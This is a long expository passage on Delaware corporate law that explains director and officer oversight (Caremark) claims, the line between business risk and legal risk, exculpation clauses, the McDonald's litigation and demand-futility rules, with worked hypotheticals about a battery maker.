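Delaware's judges know that outsiders often suffer most when corporate oversight fails. *In Search of the Caremark Junction* (Zharov, 2023) quotes a 2020 opinion in which Sam Glasscock, a judge of the Court of Chancery, admitted that the facts of oversight cases often provoke judges' sympathy. He left it to academics to discuss whether oversight liability should also serve as "a blunt but useful tool to encourage good corporate citizenship".

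### Business risk and legal risk

Courts apply the rule to oversight claims mainly by distinguishing business risk from legal risk. Business risk is the chance that a lawful choice will lose money. Legal risk is the chance that the company will violate positive law (binding statutes and regulations). Directors may accept as much business risk as they honestly think worthwhile, but they have no discretion to have the company break the law.

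In the Citigroup case, the bank had suffered enormous losses on assets tied to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Its shareholders argued that the directors had ignored signs of trouble in that market. Chandler acknowledged the warning signs, but they pointed to losses on lawful investments, and taking such risks is a bank's business. He held that even catastrophic losses are not evidence of misconduct. In a passage Zharov quotes, he wrote that oversight duties do not make directors personally liable "for failure to predict the future".

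In a case Glasscock decided in 2011, Goldman Sachs shareholders argued that the bank's pay practices encouraged employees to take excessive risks, and that the directors had failed to monitor what the employees then did. Glasscock held that legal actions within management's discretion are not red flags, even if they are risky. They show a board that the bank is taking risks, but not that anyone is breaking the law.

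In 2015 the board of ProAssurance, which insures doctors and hospitals against malpractice claims, decided to insure a larger health care institution than the company usually took on. The board tried to monitor the risk, but the liabilities exceeded the company's reserves and cost it $51.5 million, as Morris James recounts. Will dismissed the shareholders' suit in 2023. Misjudging a customer is a mistake in an insurer's main line of work, and courts leave such mistakes to the market. "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white", Will wrote, a line Zurn repeated in the Boeing opinion.

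The investment bank B. Riley Financial lost far more, in a case that involved a crime. In 2023 it helped buy out the public shareholders of Franchise Group, which ran chains such as The Vitamin Shoppe. Franchise Group's leader, Brian Kahn, was a friend of the bank's founder, Bryant Riley. According to the complaint, the board relied on January projections when it considered the deal in May, although new ones uploaded three days before the meeting showed earnings down by nearly 30%. The meeting lasted just over an hour. B. Riley committed $216.5 million to the purchase and combined its existing loans to Kahn's investment firm into one of about $201 million.

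That November, the co-founder of Prophecy, an outside fund manager, pleaded guilty to conspiring to hide $294 million in losses, and news reports soon described Kahn as a co-conspirator. Franchise Group filed for bankruptcy a year later, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million. A shareholder accused the directors of ignoring red flags, including the falling projections, downgrades of Franchise Group's debt and the weak security for Kahn's loans.

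Will (2026) dismissed the claim in *Marchner v. Riley*. The alleged red flags were ordinary concerns about credit and valuation, which a bank's directors weigh whenever they invest. The fraud had happened at Prophecy, and B. Riley's directors had no duty to monitor another company's compliance with the law. At most, they had investigated a purchase carelessly, and the company's charter protected them from paying damages for carelessness. When they learned of possible illegality, they had two law firms investigate whether the bank was involved.

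### Whether business risk can ever be enough

The financial cases are fairly easy because investors expect banks and insurers to take financial risks. The case involving the software company SolarWinds was harder. Companies and government agencies used its products to manage their computer networks, and Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, and the share price fell by almost 40%. According to the complaint, the full board had not discussed cybersecurity once in the two years before the company discovered the attack.

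In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for a company like SolarWinds but found no credible allegation that it had broken the law. The shareholders relied on Securities and Exchange Commission guidance about what companies should disclose and on a New York Stock Exchange guide to cybersecurity, neither of which was positive law on how to protect a network. Without such a law, the amount a company spends on keeping criminals out is a business decision. Glasscock also doubted that a crime by outsiders has a close enough connection to the board, since the company is the victim.

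Glasscock left open whether business risk alone could ever support an oversight claim. No Delaware court had imposed liability for failing to monitor it, but he thought it possible to imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would lead to liability. He didn't describe one, but an example might be a board that knows a lawful product is about to ruin the company and refuses to discuss it until the directors have collected their bonuses. He didn't have to settle the question because the SolarWinds shareholders had not shown bad faith under either version of the usual test. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023, and in August 2026 Zurn could still quote his statement that no Delaware court had imposed such liability.

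Judges of the Court of Chancery disagree about whether oversight claims can reach beyond lawbreaking. Dechert's *Caremark Claim Based on Business Risks Dismissed* contrasts Glasscock's remark with Will's position in the ProAssurance case that directors have broad discretion as long as the conduct is lawful. Will went further in the B. Riley opinion, requiring a plaintiff to allege conscious disregard of evidence that the company was violating positive law. Travis Laster took a broader view of the duty in the McDonald's litigation. Paul Hastings' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Duty of Oversight and Care Claims* quotes his statement that a director who learns that the company "is suffering or will suffer harm" must respond. The harm apparently need not involve illegality.

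So far the disagreement has not helped plaintiffs. The law professors Adi Libson and Gideon Parchomovsky, whom Zharov cites, reported in 2022 that courts had granted every motion to dismiss in cases about commercial risks. Even in Laster's view, a board that considers a business risk and decides to accept it has responded, and the business judgment rule protects that response.

### *Massey* and the ban on profitable lawbreaking

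On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders brought a derivative suit against the company's directors and officers. Before the court ruled, Massey agreed to merge with a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources. Shareholders who give up their shares in a merger normally lose the right to continue a derivative suit, so the plaintiffs asked Leo Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, to stop the deal.

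To decide whether to block the merger, Strine had to assess how strong the plaintiffs' claims were. The plaintiffs described a board dominated by its chief executive, Don Blankenship. By Zurn's summary, they alleged that he "knowingly flouted" mine safety laws, had the company act with open aggression toward its regulators, and consciously put miners at risk to cut costs. Strine found it reasonably conceivable that Massey's leaders had acted in bad faith. But he refused to block the merger because he was not persuaded that the claims were worth enough to matter compared with the price Alpha was paying. The merger went ahead, and those shareholders never got a trial.

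Lawyers remember the opinion for Strine's statement that "Delaware law does not charter lawbreakers." The state's corporation statute allows companies to pursue only lawful business by lawful acts, so directors who knowingly have a company break the law for profit are disloyal to the company. Suppose that proper ventilation would cost a mine $10 million a year and the fine for going without it is $2 million. A director who decides to skip the ventilation and pay the fine breaches the duty of loyalty, even though the decision saves the shareholders $8 million. The business judgment rule does not apply, because a board may not choose to break the law.

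A claim modeled on *Massey* differs slightly from an ordinary red-flag claim. Zharov explains that in a red-flag case the directors consciously ignore signs of a violation, while in a *Massey* case they consciously put profit ahead of obeying the law. The conduct alleged in a *Massey* case is worse and correspondingly harder to prove.

Boeing's shareholders argued that the board's production targets met this test, but Zurn found little resemblance. The shareholders did not allege that the targets broke any law, or that Boeing had a "defiant and adversarial relationship" to the law. They asked the court to infer from the directors' knowledge of general safety risks that they also knew the factories could not meet the targets lawfully. Demanding targets make shortcuts more tempting, but directors can set them while sincerely expecting managers to slow down when necessary, as Boeing's managers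 sometimes did.

A shareholder challenging a production target under *Massey* would need something like a report to the board that a factory could meet the target only by skipping required inspections, followed by a board vote to keep the target. Boards seldom receive such reports. Pressure to produce usually leads to violations further down the company, by employees whom nobody told to break a rule, and the principle does not cover directors who set a hard target without knowing how employees will meet it.

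### The warning in *Clem v. Skinner*

Nearly every successful oversight claim requires a violation of positive law, but such a violation is far from sufficient. The pharmacy chain Walgreens had programmed its software to dispense insulin pens in boxes of five, even to patients who needed fewer, which led to early refills and overcharging of government health programs. In January 2017 the audit committee learned of an investigation into insulin sales, and that October it learned of the specific allegations. The company had changed the software by April 2018. In 2019 it admitted responsibility and paid $209.2 million.

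In *Clem v. Skinner*, Will (2024) dismissed the shareholders' suit because the directors had monitored the problem and the company had fixed it. Will also warned against filing an oversight claim whenever the government announces an investigation or a company agrees to a large settlement. Will argued that such claims drain money from the companies they are supposed to benefit and risk weakening the "core protections of the business judgment rule".

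The point about money is persuasive, because the Walgreens suit lasted nearly three years even though the plaintiffs had seen from the company's records before they sued that it had corrected the billing. The point about the rule needs more care, because Will took the phrase "core protections" from Chandler's Citigroup opinion, where it concerned directors' freedom to pursue risky transactions. Shareholders may want a bank to make risky loans, but that is no reason to give a pharmacy more freedom to overcharge Medicare. The warning makes more sense if it concerns how a board responds to a violation. A board deciding how quickly to replace faulty software has to weigh costs and priorities, much as in any business decision, and a judge looking back will be tempted to think it should have moved faster.

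### When a safety problem is both

A single safety problem can involve both business and legal risks. During one Boeing repair, the workers' inexperience was a business risk, and the missing removal record violated federal rules.

A chemical plant might have an aging valve that would cost $2 million to replace. If no regulation covers the valve, the directors may decide to wait another year, and the business judgment rule will protect them if it bursts. But if a regulation requires replacement after ten years and the valve is eleven years old, knowingly waiting is a breach of loyalty, even though the danger is the same.

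Comparing SolarWinds with the drug maker Teligent suggests how much it can matter whether accusers can point to a body of binding rules. Shareholders who accused SolarWinds' directors of neglecting a danger central to the business had no such rules to point to, and they lost. Bonadurer reports in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* that in September 2025 the Court of Chancery largely refused to dismiss claims that Teligent's directors and officers had failed to set up systems to oversee compliance with binding Food and Drug Administration rules. The cases differed in other ways too, and SolarWinds had at least given the subject to board committees.

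There is a good case for drawing the line at lawbreaking. Directors can learn from regulations in advance which choices are no longer theirs, and regulations are written by legislators and agencies rather than by a judge who already knows about the accident. If courts held directors liable for lawful but dangerous decisions, judges would have to invent safety standards for industries they know little about. The drawback is that directors have least to fear from oversight claims where a hazard is new and legislators have not yet dealt with it, as with some risks from AI. A company that successfully lobbies against a safety rule also keeps its choices about that hazard protected as business decisions.

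Binding law is often unclear. A statute may require "reasonable" precautions, which leaves a board to weigh costs against dangers much as it would without the statute. Zharov concedes that the line between business decisions and lawbreaking is far from clear and proposes focusing on whether directors knew, or were reasonably likely to know, that the company was violating an external law. That focus helps a court decide cases like Walgreens, where a legal duty plainly existed, but it doesn't cover dangers that the law permits. It also gives plaintiffs little help when the law is vague, because directors can then more easily hold an honest belief that they are acting lawfully. Zurn notes that a court will not find bad faith in directors who held that belief and tried in good faith to correct any violation.

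## Charter clauses that remove liability for carelessness

The business judgment rule does not protect directors who make decisions with gross negligence, so in principle they owe the company for the losses they cause. They almost never pay, because nearly every large Delaware company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, has an exculpation clause that removes this liability. Delaware's legislature first allowed these clauses in 1986, after a court decision and an insurance shortage raised fears that capable people would stop serving on boards.

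### *Van Gorkom* and the insurance shortage

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale after two hours' consideration, so the business judgment rule did not protect them. The buyer had offered well above the market price for the shares. *From Directors to Officers* (McCarthy, Weiksner and Palmiter) reports that the directors agreed to pay $23.5 million, of which insurance covered only $10 million. Jay Pritzker, the buyer's controlling shareholder, paid the rest even though he was not a defendant. The directors apparently lost no money themselves, but few others could count on someone else to pay what insurance didn't cover.

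Companies normally insured their directors against claims like this one, but in the mid-1980s the usual policies became hard to obtain. According to the official summary of the 1986 bill, the shortage threatened the quality and stability of corporate governance. It is less clear how much *Van Gorkom* contributed to the shortage. *Sticky Charters?* (Frankenreiter and Talley, 2026) cites a former chief justice of Delaware who thought that takeovers had started the shortage and the case had made it worse. It also cites an industry representative who knew of no response to the case in the insurance market.

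The legislature let each company decide through its charter whether to remove directors' liability for carelessness, rather than capping liability for every company. A lawyer involved in the drafting later argued that shareholders' consent gave this solution more legitimacy. In a random sample of 180 Delaware companies on the New York Stock Exchange, over 90% had adopted a clause within a year. By 2020, over 95% of Delaware's public companies had one, so investors who want directors to be liable for gross negligence have very few companies to choose from.

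### What a charter may and may not remove

Section 102(b)(7), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, lets a charter eliminate or limit directors' and officers' personal liability for breaching their duties. It covers only "monetary damages", and only what they would owe to the company or its shareholders. The statute then lists five kinds of liability that no charter can remove:

1. Liability for any breach of the duty of loyalty.
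2. Liability for acting, or failing to act, in bad faith, and for deliberate misconduct or knowingly breaking the law.
3. Directors' liability under section 174, which concerns unlawful dividends and share repurchases.
4. Liability for a transaction that gave the director or officer an improper personal benefit.
5. Officers' liability in a lawsuit that the company brings, or that a shareholder brings on its behalf.

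The Delaware statute that permits these clauses never mentions the duty of care. Lawyers describe the clauses as covering care because the statute's exceptions leave little other director liability to remove. Most charters follow the statute's wording closely. Facebook's, for example, removes its directors' liability "to the fullest extent permitted by law" and automatically adopts any further protection Delaware later allows.

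A successful oversight claim falls under at least two of the exceptions. Since *Stone v. Ritter*, conscious neglect of the job has been a breach of loyalty, and it is also an omission not in good faith. The second exception also plainly covers a director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit, as in *Massey*.

Under the statute, a clause does not cover anything that happened before the company adopted it, so a board can't escape liability for a disaster by amending the charter afterwards. Repealing a clause does not normally make directors liable for what they did while it was in force, so shareholders usually can't remove the protection retroactively.

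### How the clause affects an oversight claim

Suppose a carmaker's directors skim several reports of faulty brakes and spend only a few minutes on the subject, and the company later pays $300 million for a recall. A court might well find gross negligence. If the charter had no exculpation clause, shareholders could sue the directors for the $300 million for breaching the duty of care, much as Trans Union's shareholders sued theirs. With the clause, the directors owe nothing unless the shareholders can show bad faith.

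Oversight claims would require bad faith even without exculpation clauses, because *Stone* made it an element of the claim. The clauses prevent shareholders from taking the easier route of suing the same directors for gross negligence over the same events. Removing the clauses (an idea taken up later) would therefore help shareholders by opening that route, though they would still have to get past the board's control of the lawsuit.

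In 2015, the Delaware Supreme Court decided how early in a case the clause takes effect. The ruling covered disputes over two buyouts by controlling shareholders. In one, an Italian drug maker that already owned 65.4% of Cornerstone Therapeutics had bought the remaining shares at a 78% premium. Committees of independent directors had negotiated both deals, but shareholders argued that the terms were unfair and sued those directors along with the controlling shareholders. Because the controlling shareholders had a conflict of interest, the defendants would presumptively have to prove that the deals were fair. The Court of Chancery reluctantly concluded that precedent required it to keep every director in the case until the question of fairness was settled.

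*In re Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc* (Strine, 2015) reversed the lower court and held that a shareholder who seeks only damages must plead, against each director the clause protects, a claim that it does not cover. The shareholder must allege facts suggesting that the director had a selfish interest in the deal, served someone else's interest out of a lack of independence, or acted in bad faith. Otherwise the judge dismisses that director at once, even if the claims against others continue. Strine reasoned that without this rule, directors might refuse to serve on negotiating committees, or reject good deals just to stay out of court.

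In an oversight case, the plaintiff can usually proceed only by alleging bad faith. Suppose the carmaker has ten directors, and four sit on a safety committee that received a memo saying the brakes violated federal standards. If those four discussed the memo and agreed to do nothing, the complaint may state a claim against them. To state a claim against the other six, it must include facts showing that they also knew, not just an allegation that "the board" ignored the problem.

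The shareholders in *Cornerstone* objected that they might not be able to find out a director's motives before discovery. Strine answered that they could add the independent directors later if evidence turned up within the three years that Delaware allows for such claims. That is a reasonable answer in a buyout case, because the controlling shareholder usually remains a defendant and has to hand over documents. It works less well for oversight claims, because if none of the directors had a selfish interest and the judge dismisses all of them, there may be no defendant left to provide the evidence.

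The clause also helps directors keep control of the lawsuit. In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, Montgomery-Reeves (2021) held that shareholders can't avoid making a demand on the board by accusing its members of carelessness that the charter excuses, since such a claim is unlikely to make directors liable.

### Remedies that remain

An exculpation clause removes damages for careless conduct but does not make the conduct lawful. A court can still issue an injunction, as National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* (2023) notes, and in some cases rescind a transaction. Shareholders can vote directors out or, under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, remove them. Outside advisers who help someone breach the duty of care may have to pay damages even when the charter protects the person they helped,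 according to Mintz (2022).

These remedies are more useful in a dispute over a merger than after a failure of oversight. A judge can stop a careless merger before it closes, but shareholders normally learn about neglected brakes or contaminated food after people have been hurt. Oversight failures also seldom involve a transaction that a judge could undo. Removing directors may help the company in future, but it does not recover the money it lost.

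Regulators and prosecutors are a more serious concern for directors and officers, because a charter limits only their liability to the company and its shareholders. No clause in the McDonald's charter could have prevented the Securities and Exchange Commission's January 2023 cease-and-desist order over misconduct by the company's senior executives, which Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers* (2023) describes.

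### The 2022 extension to officers

The 1986 statute covered only directors. Delaware law then treated out-of-state directors, but not officers, as having agreed to be sued in its courts, so shareholders seldom sued officers. After that changed, the statute's omission of officers began to matter. Jones Day's *Delaware Authorizes 102(b)(7) Exculpation of Senior Officers* (2022) explains that shareholders challenging a merger could continue their suit against officers after the court dismissed similar claims against the directors. Since August 2022, charters have been able to protect some officers too.

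The protection extends to three groups:

- anyone serving as president, chief executive, chief operating officer, chief financial officer, chief legal officer, controller, treasurer or chief accounting officer
- the executives whom federal securities rules require the company to name when it reports executive pay
- officers who have agreed to let the company identify them as officers for the purpose of receiving Delaware lawsuits

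Chief safety officers are not on the list of titles, so they qualify only if they are among the named executives or have made the necessary agreement. But shareholders may also find it harder to bring an unlisted officer who lives in another state before a Delaware judge, because the statute borrows its list from the law that makes officers answerable in Delaware's courts.

To protect its officers, an existing company has to amend its charter, which ordinarily takes a majority of all outstanding shares (*Officer Exculpation Under Delaware Law*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Unvoted shares therefore count against the proposal. JetBlue's amendment failed with 48.7% of the shares in favor because about a quarter of the shares went unvoted. Such failures are uncommon. Lopez's *Officer Exculpation in 2025* examined about 30 proposals from that spring and found three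 that failed, all because of high voting thresholds and low turnout.

Most companies have not asked for this protection for their officers. Frankenreiter and Talley used the language model GPT-4 to read 5,651 charter documents and found that fewer than 20% of Delaware's public companies had adopted it within two years. In a check of 120 documents, their data matched human assistants' readings 97% of the time. Adoption has been somewhat higher among large companies. McCarthy and colleagues count 177 adopters among roughly 650 Delaware companies in the Fortune 1000, or about 27%. Even these large companies have been slower to adopt it than companies were to adopt protection for directors in 1986.

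A slight majority of companies that went public after the law changed also left officers out of their new charters, so the trouble of holding a vote does not explain the difference very well. Frankenreiter and Talley think companies may be waiting to see how courts treat the clauses, or the clauses may not matter much because companies have other ways to protect officers. Investors do not seem to be holding companies back either, since share prices barely moved when companies proposed protecting officers. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, does generally oppose such proposals, arguing that officers are already well paid for the risk of litigation.

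The clauses also protect officers much less than they protect directors. Under the fifth exception, an officer remains liable "in any action by or in the right of the corporation". That includes derivative suits, so the clause protects officers only in direct suits, such as one over a poor merger price. Because oversight claims are derivative, no charter protects an officer from one. In a derivative suit, shareholders can even seek damages for gross negligence from an officer, though usually not from a director.

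### The McDonald's rulings

Shareholders have reason to concentrate on officers, who are easier to blame than directors because they work at the company full time and see warnings first. The McDonald's litigation shows why such a suit is attractive and how it can fail.

David Fairhurst was McDonald's global chief people officer from 2015 until 2019, when the company dismissed him for cause. McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties* reports that his job was to provide a "safe and respectful workplace". Shareholders accused him of consciously ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. He responded that officers who are not directors have no duty of oversight.

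In January 2023, Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected that argument in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. He reasoned partly that a board depends on the officers who manage the company day to day for information. An officer's duty is generally narrower than a director's, however. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein describe it in *2024 Caremark Developments* as mainly a duty to report red flags upward within the officer's own area. A finance chief would not normally have to look for harassment, but anyone who saw an especially glaring sign of trouble might have to report it. Harassment was squarely within Fairhurst's area, and Laster allowed the claim to continue.

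Five weeks later, Laster ruled on the claims against the nine directors. The directors argued that no red flag had reached them, but the complaint described several from 2018. Employees filed a coordinated wave of harassment complaints with a federal agency, workers in ten cities went on strike, and a US senator wrote to the company. In December the directors learned that Fairhurst had pulled an employee onto his lap at a party in front of more than thirty colleagues. The investigation also turned up an incident from 2016. Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald’s Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, called repeated harassment by the head of human resources "the most vibrant of red flags".

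The board's audit committee kept Fairhurst on but took away half of his target bonus and had him sign a last-chance letter. During 2019, though, the directors worked with management to hire outside consultants, rewrite the company's policies, introduce new training and give franchisees more help. Because of this response, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors.

The shareholders also challenged how the board dismissed the chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee. The directors treated the dismissal as without cause, which let him keep millions of dollars in pay. The shareholders said a proper investigation would have uncovered three more relationships. Laster found no breach of the duty of care. He added that even if the directors should have investigated more thoroughly, the exculpation clause in the company's charter would have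 protected them from paying damages.

### Why officers remain hard to reach

On the day of the March ruling for the directors, the court also dismissed the rest of the suit, including the claims against former officers such as Fairhurst, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The claim against Fairhurst belonged to McDonald's, and because the shareholders had failed to show that the directors themselves faced a serious threat of liability, they had no good reason to take the decision to sue him away from the board. Laster had found the allegations against Fairhurst strong enough to proceed, but no court ever tried them.

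A company that wants to sue may still be unable to prove an oversight claim. Segway, which makes personal transport devices, sued its former president, Cai, for ignoring signs of trouble with its customers and accounts. The demand rule was no obstacle because the company itself was suing, but the court dismissed the claim in December 2023 because the complaint did not show bad faith. Weinstein and colleagues report that the court regarded falling sales and unpaid bills as ordinary financial matters, far from evidence of illegality.

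A company or shareholder could instead accuse an officer of gross negligence, which requires no proof of bad faith and which no charter excuses in a derivative suit. This is probably the most useful option that the 2022 amendment left for plaintiffs. A judge might resist the claim if it looked like an oversight claim under another name, because the court in *Segway* held firmly to the bad-faith requirement. The board would also normally still decide whether to bring the claim, and directors have reasons to hesitate before suing an executive they chose and supervised, since the executive's natural defense is that the board knew just as much.

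### One unread report, four outcomes

Suppose a company makes home batteries, and customers have reported a few fires. The company orders a laboratory test. The report goes to the director who leads the board's safety committee and to the chief safety officer, who is one of the company's named executives. Both know that an important decision depends on the report, but they leave it unopened for two months. Assume that this is gross negligence but not bad faith, and that the charter protects directors and officers as far as the statute allows.

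In one version of the story, the report confirms that the batteries can catch fire. The company keeps selling them and later spends an extra $80 million on a recall. The company suffered the loss, so the suit is derivative.

In another version, the report concludes that the fault lies in the wiring in customers' homes, not in the batteries. Meanwhile, the shareholders are voting on whether to sell the company. Because nobody has read the report, the company tells them that an expensive recall is likely, and they accept $40 a share for stock worth $50. The shareholders themselves have suffered this loss, so they can bring a direct suit.

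| | Direct suit over the low sale price | Derivative suit over the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Owes no damages, because the clause covers carelessness | Owes no damages, for the same reason |
| Chief safety officer | Owes no damages, because the clause covers named executives in direct suits | May owe damages, because no clause can protect an officer in a suit on the company's behalf |

Although the conduct is the same in all four cases, only the chief safety officer can be held liable, and only in the derivative suit. If the charter did not mention officers, or if the statute did not cover the chief safety officer, the direct suit against that officer could also succeed, but the director would still owe nothing.

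The results change if the two of them read the report confirming the danger, understood that the law required a recall, and put the report away until after the holiday season. That would be bad faith, and the clause would protect neither of them. But the $80 million claim would still belong to the company, and the director would sit on the board that decides whether to pursue it.

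## Who controls the lawsuit: demand, demand futility and evidence before suit

The battery maker's $80 million claim is an asset of the company, like an unpaid invoice, and the board manages the company's assets. A shareholder who wants to bring the claim instead must first persuade a judge that the board can't decide impartially whether to sue.

### Why the board decides

In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, Montgomery-Reeves gives several reasons for leaving a company's lawsuits to its board. The directors can try to fix the problem without going to court. Shareholders' lawyers also find it harder to file strike suits, weak cases that a company will pay to settle. And an impartial board may decide that even a claim the company would probably win isn't worth the time and money.

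The more people an oversight failure has hurt, the more reason the company has to avoid proving it, because those people can use the proof in their own suits against the company. Suppose customers whose houses burned down are also suing the battery maker. To win against its own director, the company would have to prove that the director knew the batteries were dangerous and let the sales continue, which would be excellent evidence for the customers. If the director could pay at most $20 million and the customers are claiming $300 million, a board thinking only of the company's money might well decide not to sue the director.

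These reasons hold only if the directors can judge impartially, so the law makes an exception for boards that can't.

### Why shareholders don't ask

Rule 23.1 of the Court of Chancery requires a derivative complaint to "state with particularity" what the shareholder did to get the board to act, or why the shareholder didn't try. In an ordinary lawsuit, a plaintiff only has to give the defendants fair notice of the claim. Under Rule 23.1, the judge still assumes that the specific facts in the complaint are true and draws reasonable inferences from them in the shareholder's favor, but disregards general accusations. A shareholder who alleges that the board knowingly ignored the risk of fire therefore needs to include specific facts, such as that four named directors received a laboratory report on March 3 that described the fires.

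The rule lets shareholders either make a demand or explain why it would be futile, but in practice they almost never make a demand. In *Spiegel v. Buntrock* (1990), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a shareholder who asks the board to sue concedes that the board can consider the request impartially. The board usually refuses, and the business judgment rule then protects the refusal. To proceed with the suit, the shareholder has to show something wrong with how the directors handled the request, such as bad faith or a careless investigation.

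A shareholder who makes a demand may also have to wait while other shareholders, who plead futility, sue over the same events. The Delaware Court of Chancery tends to let those suits go first, though it has declined to adopt a blanket rule. In the litigation that followed the 737 MAX crashes, for example, it paused the suit of a shareholder whose demand Boeing's board had refused.

### Three questions about each director

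The current test for futility comes from a dispute at Facebook. In 2016 the company's board approved a new class of shares that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and still control the company. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan about a week before trial. By then it had spent about $21.8 million on its defense, and it paid the shareholders' lawyers $68.7 million. Without first making a demand on the board, a pension fund then brought a derivative suit to make Zuckerberg and five other directors repay this money.

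The Delaware Supreme Court used the case to replace two older tests with one. Courts must now ask three questions about each director:

1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

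If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half of the board, the shareholder may sue without first making a demand. Half is enough because a board needs a majority to act. If six of twelve directors have a conflict, the other six can't outvote them.

Under one of the older tests, from 1984, courts asked whether the challenged decision was a valid exercise of business judgment. That was a reasonable shortcut when a careless director could expect to pay damages and so would want to block the suit. Exculpation clauses and *Cornerstone* removed that risk, so the court dropped the shortcut.

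Facebook had nine directors when the fund sued, so the fund had to disqualify five. Facebook did not defend the impartiality of three: Zuckerberg, the chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, and Marc Andreessen. Andreessen had sat on the committee that negotiated with Zuckerberg and, according to the complaint, texted him during a committee call about how the committee was receiving his arguments. One message read "This line of argument is not helping". The fund conceded that two directors who had joined in 2018, long after the vote, were impartial. It therefore had to disqualify two of the remaining four.

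None of those four had profited from the plan, and the charter shielded them from liability for carelessness, so the fund had to show that two of them were "beholden" to Zuckerberg. Friendship or business ties count only if they are strong enough to bias the director's judgment. The court found that the fund had not shown such ties for enough of them, and the suit ended.

### Counting to six

Now suppose the battery maker has twelve directors. All four members of the safety committee read the report, knew the law required a recall, and agreed to delay it until after the holidays. The chief executive, who also sits on the board, sold $20 million of shares during those weeks, before the recall drove the price down. The finance chief, also a director, depends on the chief executive for pay and promotion. The other six directors received a summary of the report and barely glanced at it, which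 the judge considers grossly negligent.

| Directors | Reason for a conflict | Conflicts without an exculpation clause | Conflicts with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Personal benefit from the delay | 1 | 1 |
| Four safety committee members | Likely liability for bad faith | 4 | 4 |
| Finance chief | Dependence on the chief executive | 1 | 1 |
| Six other directors | Gross negligence | 6 | 0 |
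| Total | | 12 | 6 |

With the clause, the shareholder has exactly the six directors needed. If the complaint doesn't show that one of the committee members understood the need for a recall, the count drops to five and the whole suit fails. The evidence against the other three members is as strong as before, but the seven impartial directors now decide whether to pursue the claims.

A change in the board can also prevent a shareholder from showing that demand is futile, because the court considers the directors in office when the shareholder files the complaint, not those in office when the oversight failed. Suppose six of a company's twelve directors have a conflict because they served on the committee responsible. Demand is excused because they make up half the board. If one of them retires before the shareholder sues and the company appoints a replacement, only five of the twelve have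 a conflict, since the new director can't be liable for something that happened earlier. Adding two seats has the same effect, because six directors are less than half of a board of fourteen.

After a disaster, companies have good reasons to replace directors, and investors often insist on it. A board with several new members is probably better able to judge its predecessors. But the old directors usually choose the new ones, who would have to begin by voting to sue their colleagues. Delaware's courts do not treat ordinary collegiality as a lack of independence. The longer a shareholder takes to gather evidence, the more time the company has to change its board.

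Boeing's shareholders accused ten of the company's twelve directors, four more than they needed. But Zurn found no red flags, so none of the ten faced a serious threat of liability. The suit also accused thirteen officers of the same failures and sought to recover bonuses from both directors and officers. Zurn dismissed those claims too, because a board under no such threat could decide for itself whether to sue the officers.

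### Needing evidence to get evidence

In an oversight case, whether demand is futile usually depends on what each director knew. The best evidence of that is in emails, drafts and the memories of people who attended the meetings. Plaintiffs normally get this evidence through discovery, which starts only after the judge has refused to dismiss the case. The shareholder must therefore show bad faith before discovery begins.

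The Boeing plaintiffs in Delaware tried to get around this by asking for the millions of pages the company had already given to other shareholders, who were suing over the door plug accident in a federal court in Virginia. Speers and Wu's *Chancery Court Bars Discovery to Support Demand Futility* recounts the plaintiffs' argument that a second copy would burden nobody and that they were bound to get the documents eventually. The defendants answered that shareholders routinely file derivative suits alongside securities suits, so an exception here would defeat the purpose of Rule 23.1.

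Zurn refused the request for discovery on June 26, 2025. The plaintiffs had already inspected company records and found enough in them to write a complaint. Delaware's courts presume that a board can manage the company's claim, so they generally do not allow discovery to help a shareholder prove otherwise. Zurn answered the argument about burden by writing, "That a rule is easy to break does not justify breaking it". Holding off on discovery is also practical while a motion to dismiss the entire case is pending.

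The ruling shows that the rule protects the board's authority over the claim more than it saves companies the cost of searching their files, because Boeing had already done the searching. But the plaintiffs wanted the documents to find out whether the board deserved that authority. If the pages in Virginia contained an email in which a director admitted ignoring a warning, the presumption would have kept it out of the complaint. However, if shareholders could use discovery to show futility, any of them with a suspicion could search a company's email, and the prospect of that search is much of what makes a weak lawsuit worth settling.

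A finding by another judge can sometimes take the place of evidence. In two earlier cases about directors who sold shares while allegedly concealing bad news, the Court of Chancery excused demand because federal judges had already examined what those directors knew and found the allegations convincing. The Virginia ruling on Boeing's statements to investors could not take the place of evidence, partly because it did not explain which facts suggested that the directors had acted knowingly.

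### Inspecting the company's records

To get evidence before suing, a shareholder usually relies on section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets shareholders inspect certain company records for a proper purpose. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder has a "credible basis" for suspecting it. The shareholder sends the company a written demand under oath. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

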